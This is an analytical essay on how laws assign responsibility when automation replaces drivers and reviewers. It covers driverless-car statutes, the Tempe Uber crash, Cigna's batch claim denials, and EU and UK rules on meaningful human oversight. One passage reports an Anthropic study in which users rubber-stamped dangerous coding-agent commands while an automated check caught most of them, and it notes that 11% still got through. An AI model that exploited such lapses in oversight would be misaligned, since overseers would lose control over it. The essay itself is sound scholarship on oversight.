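Suppose a parked lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line. The car may not cross the line on its own. It must stop safely and propose a way round, which the supervisor approves or refuses after examining the data. If the supervisor approves, the software still does the driving. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every journey continuously, but must contact the passengers and take any necessary safety measures when the car has stopped itself safely.

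The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, has to maintain it and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The keeper must also arrange for compliance with traffic rules that aren't about driving. This last duty is the most useful part of the law for anyone repairing a similar statute, because it makes a named party responsible even for duties the drafters forgot to list. But the duty is so general that it's unclear what the keeper must arrange in specific cases, such as when a seven-year-old isn't wearing a seat belt.

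The statute doesn't limit how many cars one person can supervise, so two cars can need the same supervisor at once. The same problem can arise when one master is responsible for two ships.

### Britain: divide the role in three

In Britain, UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) divides the driver's role among three parties:

- The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in position to control it but isn't doing so.
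- The authorised self-driving entity is the company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to drive itself safely and legally.
- The licensed no-user-in-charge operator is the company that detects and responds to problems on journeys that need no such person.

Little of this is in effect yet. The government expects to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, though it planned to bring permits for pilot passenger services forward to spring 2026. Sections 46 to 53 depend on ministers authorising vehicles and licensing operators, so in practice nobody in Britain is a user-in-charge today.

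Section 46 defines the user-in-charge, and section 49 treats that person as the driver for the purposes of any law. But section 47 removes their liability for offences arising from "the way in which a vehicle is driven", so they commit no offence if the car runs a red light. They are still liable for being drunk, having no licence or leaving a child unbelted, because those offences don't concern how the car was driven.

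This approach repairs hundreds of provisions without requiring the drafters to find each mention of a driver. The general rule keeps all the provisions in force, and the immunity removes one class of offence. There is some uncertainty about which offences the immunity covers. For example, British law bans drivers from using a handheld phone. Texting probably isn't part of the way a self-driving car is driven, so the ban would still apply to its user-in-charge even though the car was designed to let that person stop watching the road.

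For such cases, section 50 lets ministers make regulations that change or clarify how older traffic legislation applies to a user-in-charge, including by amending Acts of Parliament. Lawyers often distrust powers like this because regulations get less scrutiny than a new Act. This one is fairly narrow, since it covers only legislation up to the end of the parliamentary session in which the Act passed, in May 2024. For later legislation, section 51 requires courts to apply the same immunity and driver rule unless the new law clearly shows a different intention.

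Section 48 lists the exceptions to the immunity. It stops protecting a person who:

- has not taken over by the end of the period that the car allowed for doing so;
- walks away from a car that has stopped or parked illegally;
- lets the car use a toll road without paying;
- tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it has no authorisation to.

Someone who climbs into the back seat remains the driver in law until another person takes over or the feature is off. They may commit a separate offence under section 53. That section prohibits using a vehicle with nobody in position to control it, unless the vehicle has an authorised feature for such journeys and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills somebody. People have a defence if they didn't know the facts and couldn't reasonably have known them.

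Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with an individual in control, assuming nothing can be proved about that individual's mental state. This covers offences such as speeding, which require no guilty mind, and excludes those that require knowledge, so the regulator never has to attribute knowledge to the software. After an infraction, ministers can change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

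For empty cars, much depends on regulations that ministers can make but don't have to. Section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires "the driver" to stop after an accident and give a name, but an empty car has no driver. The operator's licence could fill that gap. Ministers have a reason to write the regulations, because section 53 makes it an offence to run an empty car under the scheme without a licensed operator.

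### California: a notice instead of a ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a driverless Waymo car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. The car pulled over for their lights and siren, and the officers spoke to a Waymo employee through its voice link, according to Particle News' *California police pull over driverless Waymo after illegal U-turn*. They couldn't write a ticket because a moving-violation ticket had to go to a licensed person, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times article.

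Since 1 July 2026, an officer in that position has been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer thinks the car's driving put people at risk of injury and marks the notice for priority review.

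A manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit or have it restricted, but the traffic violation itself has no set penalty. A human who made the same U-turn would pay a fine, and would lose their licence after enough violations. For the manufacturer, the notice starts a review in which the DMV decides whether the company has to fix anything.

A more basic weakness, according to the committee paper from the California State Assembly, is that police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and it's unclear how they could check that the company had passed it on. The state therefore relies on the company to report itself, based on a paper notice left in an empty car. Sending the DMV an electronic copy when the officer issues the notice would solve this cheaply.

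The lack of a fine is easier to defend. While the legislature was considering the bill, the Judicial Council of California (2024), which makes policy for the state's courts, warned that traffic penalties are designed for individuals, not companies. Parking tickets support its point, since they go to the vehicle's owner and can be issued to a car with no driver. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo got almost as many tickets in the first six and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025. A growing fleet may explain much of the increase, but the fines evidently didn't stop the illegal parking.

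The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices officers have issued, so it's hard to tell whether the notices have changed anything. The best evidence of how California treats bad driving by an ADS comes from another part of the same reforms. Before April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, so when cars from Cruise, a rival to Waymo, blocked emergency crews in 2023, it had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the new sanctions, which let the department restrict where and when a company's cars operate, and how many.

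It used this power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway driving in its other markets.

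MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo had paused its freeway service after similar incidents on 18 May, updated its software and started again in late July. To return to freeways this time, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order does more than a fine could, because it applies to every car with the same software and lasts until the company shows it has fixed the fault. It also leaves the city service running, so the DMV can act early without closing the business. The public explanations of the order cite the incidents and don't mention a notice of noncompliance.

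California also requires remote assistants, who advise a car without driving it, to hold a valid driving licence, which can be a foreign one. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* requires the manufacturer to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or its own funds. The state has therefore assigned most of the driver's duties, but nothing directly replaces the fine.

### A driverless car passes a school bus

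Suppose an empty car drives past a school bus that has stopped to let children off. The law on school buses differs between these places, as does the law on who answers for the car:

| Place | Is it an offence? | Who answers for it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Yes, if the bus is showing its stop signal | The ADS as operator, or the registered owner if a camera on the bus caught the car | A ticket with no obvious payer, or a $225 notice to the owner |
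| Germany | Yes, if the bus has its hazard lights on and the car passes faster than walking pace | The keeper, if it neglected its duties; the supervisor, if he or she approved the manoeuvre | Action against either of them, or against the vehicle's approval |
| Britain | Only if a careful and competent driver would not have done it | The authorised self-driving entity and the licensed operator | Changes to the authorisation, its suspension or withdrawal, or a financial penalty |
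| California | Yes, if the bus is flashing its red lights | The manufacturer | A notice, a DMV review and possibly restrictions on the permit |

The German supervisor would probably escape blame. A car that misclassifies the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle doesn't request permission to pass it, so the supervisor finds out afterwards, if at all. The British test avoids this difficulty because careless driving depends on the standard of the driving, not on what anyone was thinking. In California, an officer who saw children in the road would presumably ask for priority review, and the DMV could then keep the company's cars away from schools at the start and end of the day.

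The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars in autumn 2025, five of them after the company said it had updated its software. Waymo issued a recall that December. Texas law had an operator to hold responsible for each pass, but a ticket for the first did not prevent the others. To prevent repeats, regulators need power over the whole fleet. Regulators in Germany and California have that power, and regulators in Britain will have it. Texas has since added a state authorisation that its motor vehicle department can suspend.

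### How many seconds to take back control

Cars that drive themselves for only part of a journey raise a different problem. A man stopped for speeding in Parker, Colorado, told police he wasn't responsible (Blyn, 2026, *Police issue warning after man in self-driving car says he wasn't responsible*). That excuse fails with the driver-assistance systems in most cars on sale, because the user is still the driver and has to watch the road. It's a better argument in a car that lets its users read a book and alerts them when they need to take over.

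The most specific rule on timing is in a technical regulation, UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without supervision. If the user doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must slow down and stop by itself, but normally it may not start doing so until at least 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

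Most national laws set no fixed time for the driver to take over. Germany's 2017 law on cars with a driver on board requires the system to give the driver "sufficient" time, and the driver to take over without delay. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the person in the seat, the "fallback-ready user", as able to drive and receptive to a request to intervene, but sets no time limit in that definition. Section 7 of the British Act requires the period to be long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take control, and the request to be one that people with disabilities can perceive.

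There are good reasons not to set a single takeover time in a statute. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator under non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, with a median of about 4.5 seconds for those who had been monitoring the car and 6 seconds for those who had been reading. Ten seconds would have been more than enough for most of them but far too short for the slowest. Drivers may also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them.

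So it is more important for the law to specify what happens if nobody responds. Under section 7, the car must keep driving safely and legally during the period, warn the user again at the end, and deal safely with a user who still hasn't taken over. If cars actually do this, the length of the period matters less for safety and more for deciding whom to blame.

Suppose a self-driving car on a British motorway gives its sleeping user 10 seconds to take over. During those 10 seconds he is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. After that, he can be guilty of careless driving for failing to respond. But if the car then stops dangerously in a fast lane, in breach of its authorisation requirements, section 48 restores his immunity for what results. If he wakes and takes the wheel a second before a collision the car has already made unavoidable, section 47 protects him unless his driving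 in that second falls below the normal standard and contributes to the collision.

This is much fairer than treating whoever is in the seat as the driver throughout. The safety driver convicted after a fatal Uber crash in 2018 had to watch the road the whole time, whereas a user-in-charge may look away until the car issues a request to take over. But under section 51 the sleeping man must prove that he was the user-in-charge and that his 10 seconds had not run out. His best evidence will be the car's record of when it issued the request. The company that holds that record may face a penalty if the record supports him, so the regulations should give him a right to a copy.

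## What happens when a human is kept in name only

The driver convicted after Uber's 2018 crash was in the car because its software might fail. Many laws and company procedures likewise require a person to watch a machine or approve what it proposes. Some of these people can do the job, but a nominal human lacks the time, information, skill or power to change the outcome. One example is a physician whose name goes on a Utah refill they never see.

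### Why laws ask for a human

The most common argument for requiring a human is that people catch machines' mistakes. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine will sometimes make a mistake that matters.
2. A person who checks its output will notice enough of those mistakes.
3. That person is able and willing to change the outcome in time.
4. So requiring the person leads to better outcomes.

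The argument from dignity is that somebody who loses a job or a benefit deserves to have another person consider the case, even if the machine would have reached the same answer. EU data protection law partly reflects this idea by giving people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Another argument, from accountability, is that somebody must answer for the decision, and that it is fair to blame a person who could have decided otherwise.

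Hardly anyone disputes that machines make mistakes. The other premises are less certain, and the arguments from dignity and accountability also depend on them. A doctor who signs fifty letters at once has not considered anyone's case, and it is unfair to blame a supervisor for an error they had no real chance of noticing.

### Approving what an agent proposes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for its user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users approve requests without checking them, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless.

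Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 13.6% of them refused the command. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

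| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%. Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the check alone. A law that adds human approval after an automatic safeguard assumes a much larger benefit.

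Repetition made the testers less likely to refuse dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he points out that the automated check still let through 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

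Many users choose not to approve each action. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start in a mode that skips permission requests. According to The Decoder, earlier Anthropic research found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the share passed 40% by a user's 750th session.

But people do read some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety, but they show that users are paying attention. Users decide on a plan once, before the work starts, and they usually know what the work is for.

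### Doctors who see the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained the bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. This suggests that telling a busy reviewer to be careful won't help much.

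*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on medical questions, first unaided and then with a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician's judgment of the model's cited sources mattered. Physicians kept their correct answer in 92% of such cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 35% if they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the support themselves, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, citations that were supposed to make the model's answers easier to check seem to have made its wrong answers more persuasive.

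An experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found larger effects among radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
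|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the experts rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so a law can't solve this problem just by requiring a senior reviewer. The experiment doesn't show how often such errors happen in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often.

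Results look much better in the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%, and the AI improved their diagnoses more often than it worsened them. The rate is low partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings. Pathologists adopted a harmful error in a tenth of those, which is still far better than the radiologists did.

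All of these studies test whether AI helps doctors, but a law that requires a doctor to check an AI depends on whether the doctor improves on the AI. The trials so far are discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors worked with a language model. The model raised doctors' scores in two of them, but doctors using the model did not clearly beat the model alone in any of the three. The trials used written cases, so the doctors couldn't examine a patient or notice that she seemed frightened, and the results leave out much of what a doctor could add.

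### Caseworkers, officials and judges

Evidence from government is more mixed, and some of it supports human review. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. This is evidence against a particular tendency to defer to machines, but people may defer too readily to both algorithms and human experts.

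The best example of useful review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect and staff decide which to investigate. A fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that staff also reduced a racial disparity. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, and the staff's decisions cut it to 9.

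In a study of US bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. The other 10% did better, so a court that let only those judges override the algorithm would have gained from human review.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help on tasks where the human alone outperformed the AI, and there are fewer such tasks each year.

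### Watching for a failure that rarely comes

A safety driver's job is harder in one respect than a radiologist's, because nothing prompts the driver to make a decision. Norman Mackworth studied this kind of work for the Royal Air Force, which was worried that radar operators were missing submarines. In his 1948 experiments, volunteers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more of the jumps.

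People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A supervisor can therefore miss a larger share of a machine's errors when the machine makes fewer of them.

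That doesn't make the whole system more dangerous. In 10,000 pictures, the volunteers would miss 350 tools when tools were common and 30 when they were rare. Likewise, if a machine's errors became that much rarer, fewer would get past its supervisor, but only because the machine had improved. A law that relies on the supervisor would be relying on the part of the system that had become worse at catching errors.

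### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving a Volvo through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both the driver's conduct and the company's.

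According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact, for about five seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to Newsday (2023).

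The findings on Uber are longer. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It also couldn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to watch for them.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce its severity. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

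Uber was therefore relying heavily on the driver, and it had made her job harder. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more test cars. The remaining driver had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018, so it had reason to know that drivers' attention was a problem. The NTSB found that factors contributing to the crash included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

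Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. The letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. The local office then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and received three years of supervised probation.

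At the sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The NTSB summarized the research as showing that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Both statements seem right. Vasquez was more than a nominal operator, since she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it, and the research on vigilance doesn't excuse watching television at the wheel. But Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly, and had removed the colleague and the automatic braking that might have made up for it.

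### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At the US health insurer Cigna, doctors were supposed to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system, which is much simpler than modern AI, compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

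Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours.

The savings explain why Cigna designed the system this way. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, about $135 per denial. One company document predicted that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

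Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and decided that it was justified. Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and some tests on the list may well have been unnecessary. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment.

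Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed much of the case. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their claims about PXDX, because a Cigna medical officer swore that the system had not handled their bills and they had no evidence to the contrary. Such evidence is hard to get, since a patient who receives a signed denial has little way of knowing how the doctor reached it. The order also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits. Cigna (2025) noted this in its formal answer, where it also denied breaking the law and denied that PXDX is an "algorithm".

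The rest of the case concerns what the doctors did. The plaintiffs said their health plans promised a decision by a medical director. Judge Dale Drozd let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The ruling was preliminary, and the judge had to assume that most of the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

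The case has moved slowly since then. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, which left two. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the timetable in a later *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides would argue until March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, but no court appears to have decided yet whether a 1.2-second signature counts as a doctor's decision.

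### Four separate harms

Keeping a human in name only can cause several kinds of harm, and fixing one may leave the others. The most obvious harm is that the human doesn't catch errors. Errors may even become more common, because designers can remove other safeguards if they assume a person is watching. For example, Uber's one-second delay in braking made sense only if the driver was about to act.

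Blame may also fall on the person with the least power to prevent the harm. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls that person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's 2019 account, the human in an automated system absorbs the legal and moral blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light led operators to think an open valve was closed. Official and press accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

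The idea partly fits Vasquez, because Uber's decisions contributed to the crash but only she was convicted. It fits Cigna less well, because the harm fell mainly on patients, who had even less control over the system than the doctors did.

A company that can blame a human may have less reason to fix its machine, though the evidence is mixed. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars, monitored drivers' attention and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software would have avoided hitting Herzberg. But a death, worldwide publicity and a suspension by Arizona's governor had forced the company to act. Cigna faced no comparable pressure during the decade before the investigation, and its system was saving money.

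The last harm is that the law appears to have been followed. If the clinic's doctor clicked through the agent's refills fifty at a time, an inspector would find an "individual practitioner" behind every prescription and might look no further. Something similar seems to have happened inside Cigna. A former official said colleagues had considered the plan for PXDX a "legal gray zone" until the company's lawyers approved it.

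In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer critics of a faulty algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and can blame that human if something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

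His first conclusion rests on many experiments like those described above. The second is more of an inference, because he didn't measure whether agencies would have dropped their algorithms without the policies. Some agencies would probably have used the algorithms with no human at all.

### What a weak reviewer can still do

Defenders of human review can reply that even a poor reviewer leaves a record, makes people more careful and can stop the machine. Some evidence supports each of these benefits.

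There is good evidence that keeping records helps. ProPublica could show what Cigna was doing because the company kept monthly figures on how many denials each doctor signed. The plans' promise of a medical director also gave patients something to sue over, which they would not have had if the policy had openly let a computer decide. But records help only if someone checks them. Uber had video of its drivers, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

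Reviewers can also overrule the machine, as Allegheny County staff did when they rejected wrong scores. The outside doctor who overruled Cigna had the patient's file, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. In each case the reviewer had something to check the machine's answer against and enough time to do so. Cigna's medical directors had neither when they signed in batches. Whether review helps therefore depends on these conditions, which merely requiring human approval doesn't guarantee.

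Deterrence has the weakest support. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated flight task when told they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them answer for their speed did not reduce these errors. Cigna's monthly scorecards counted how many PXDX cases each doctor had cleared.

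## Testing whether a required human can do the job

Cigna's monthly figures suggested that its doctors were signing denials without reading the claims. A regulator or court can ask for similar records wherever a law requires a human reviewer, and can test the reviewer directly. Several laws now require more than a human's presence but are vague about what the human must achieve.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

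Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

A company may escape the restriction altogether by adding a human reviewer, so it matters what the reviewer does. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

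The leading case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the details of the calculation, and said its clients made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU wanted to close a gap in which the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would have had no duty to explain it.

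The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", and it doesn't describe what a bank employee would have to do for the decision to count as their own. The case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when the software and the reviewer belong to the same company.

Later decisions help more with evidence than with the definition. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must take that claim to the regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. The explanation should make it easier to find out where, if anywhere, a human was involved.

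In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". An Uber spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has appealed. The appeal may show how much a written policy counts, but if no human was involved, the court won't need to decide how much review is enough.

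### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them.

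These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in listed fields such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither article mentions time per decision or how many errors an overseer should catch. The most concrete provision requires at least two people to separately confirm a biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. For other systems, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires a human who is able to override the system, and that regulators have no good way to verify this ability. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that automation bias is hard to prove because often nobody can establish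 what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. A provider that follows the official standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two possible forms of compliance testing. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias. Or testers could watch overseers at work and count the errors they catch, which costs more but measures whether oversight works, which is the law's aim. The paper suggests testing where the checklist gives an unclear result. That probably relies too much on the checklist, since an overseer can know about automation bias and still miss most errors.

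### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced Article 22 in its own law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

Failing this test matters less than it did under the old law. Companies may now generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British company whose human review fails the test therefore breaks these rules mainly if it didn't provide these safeguards because it had a reviewer.

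The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

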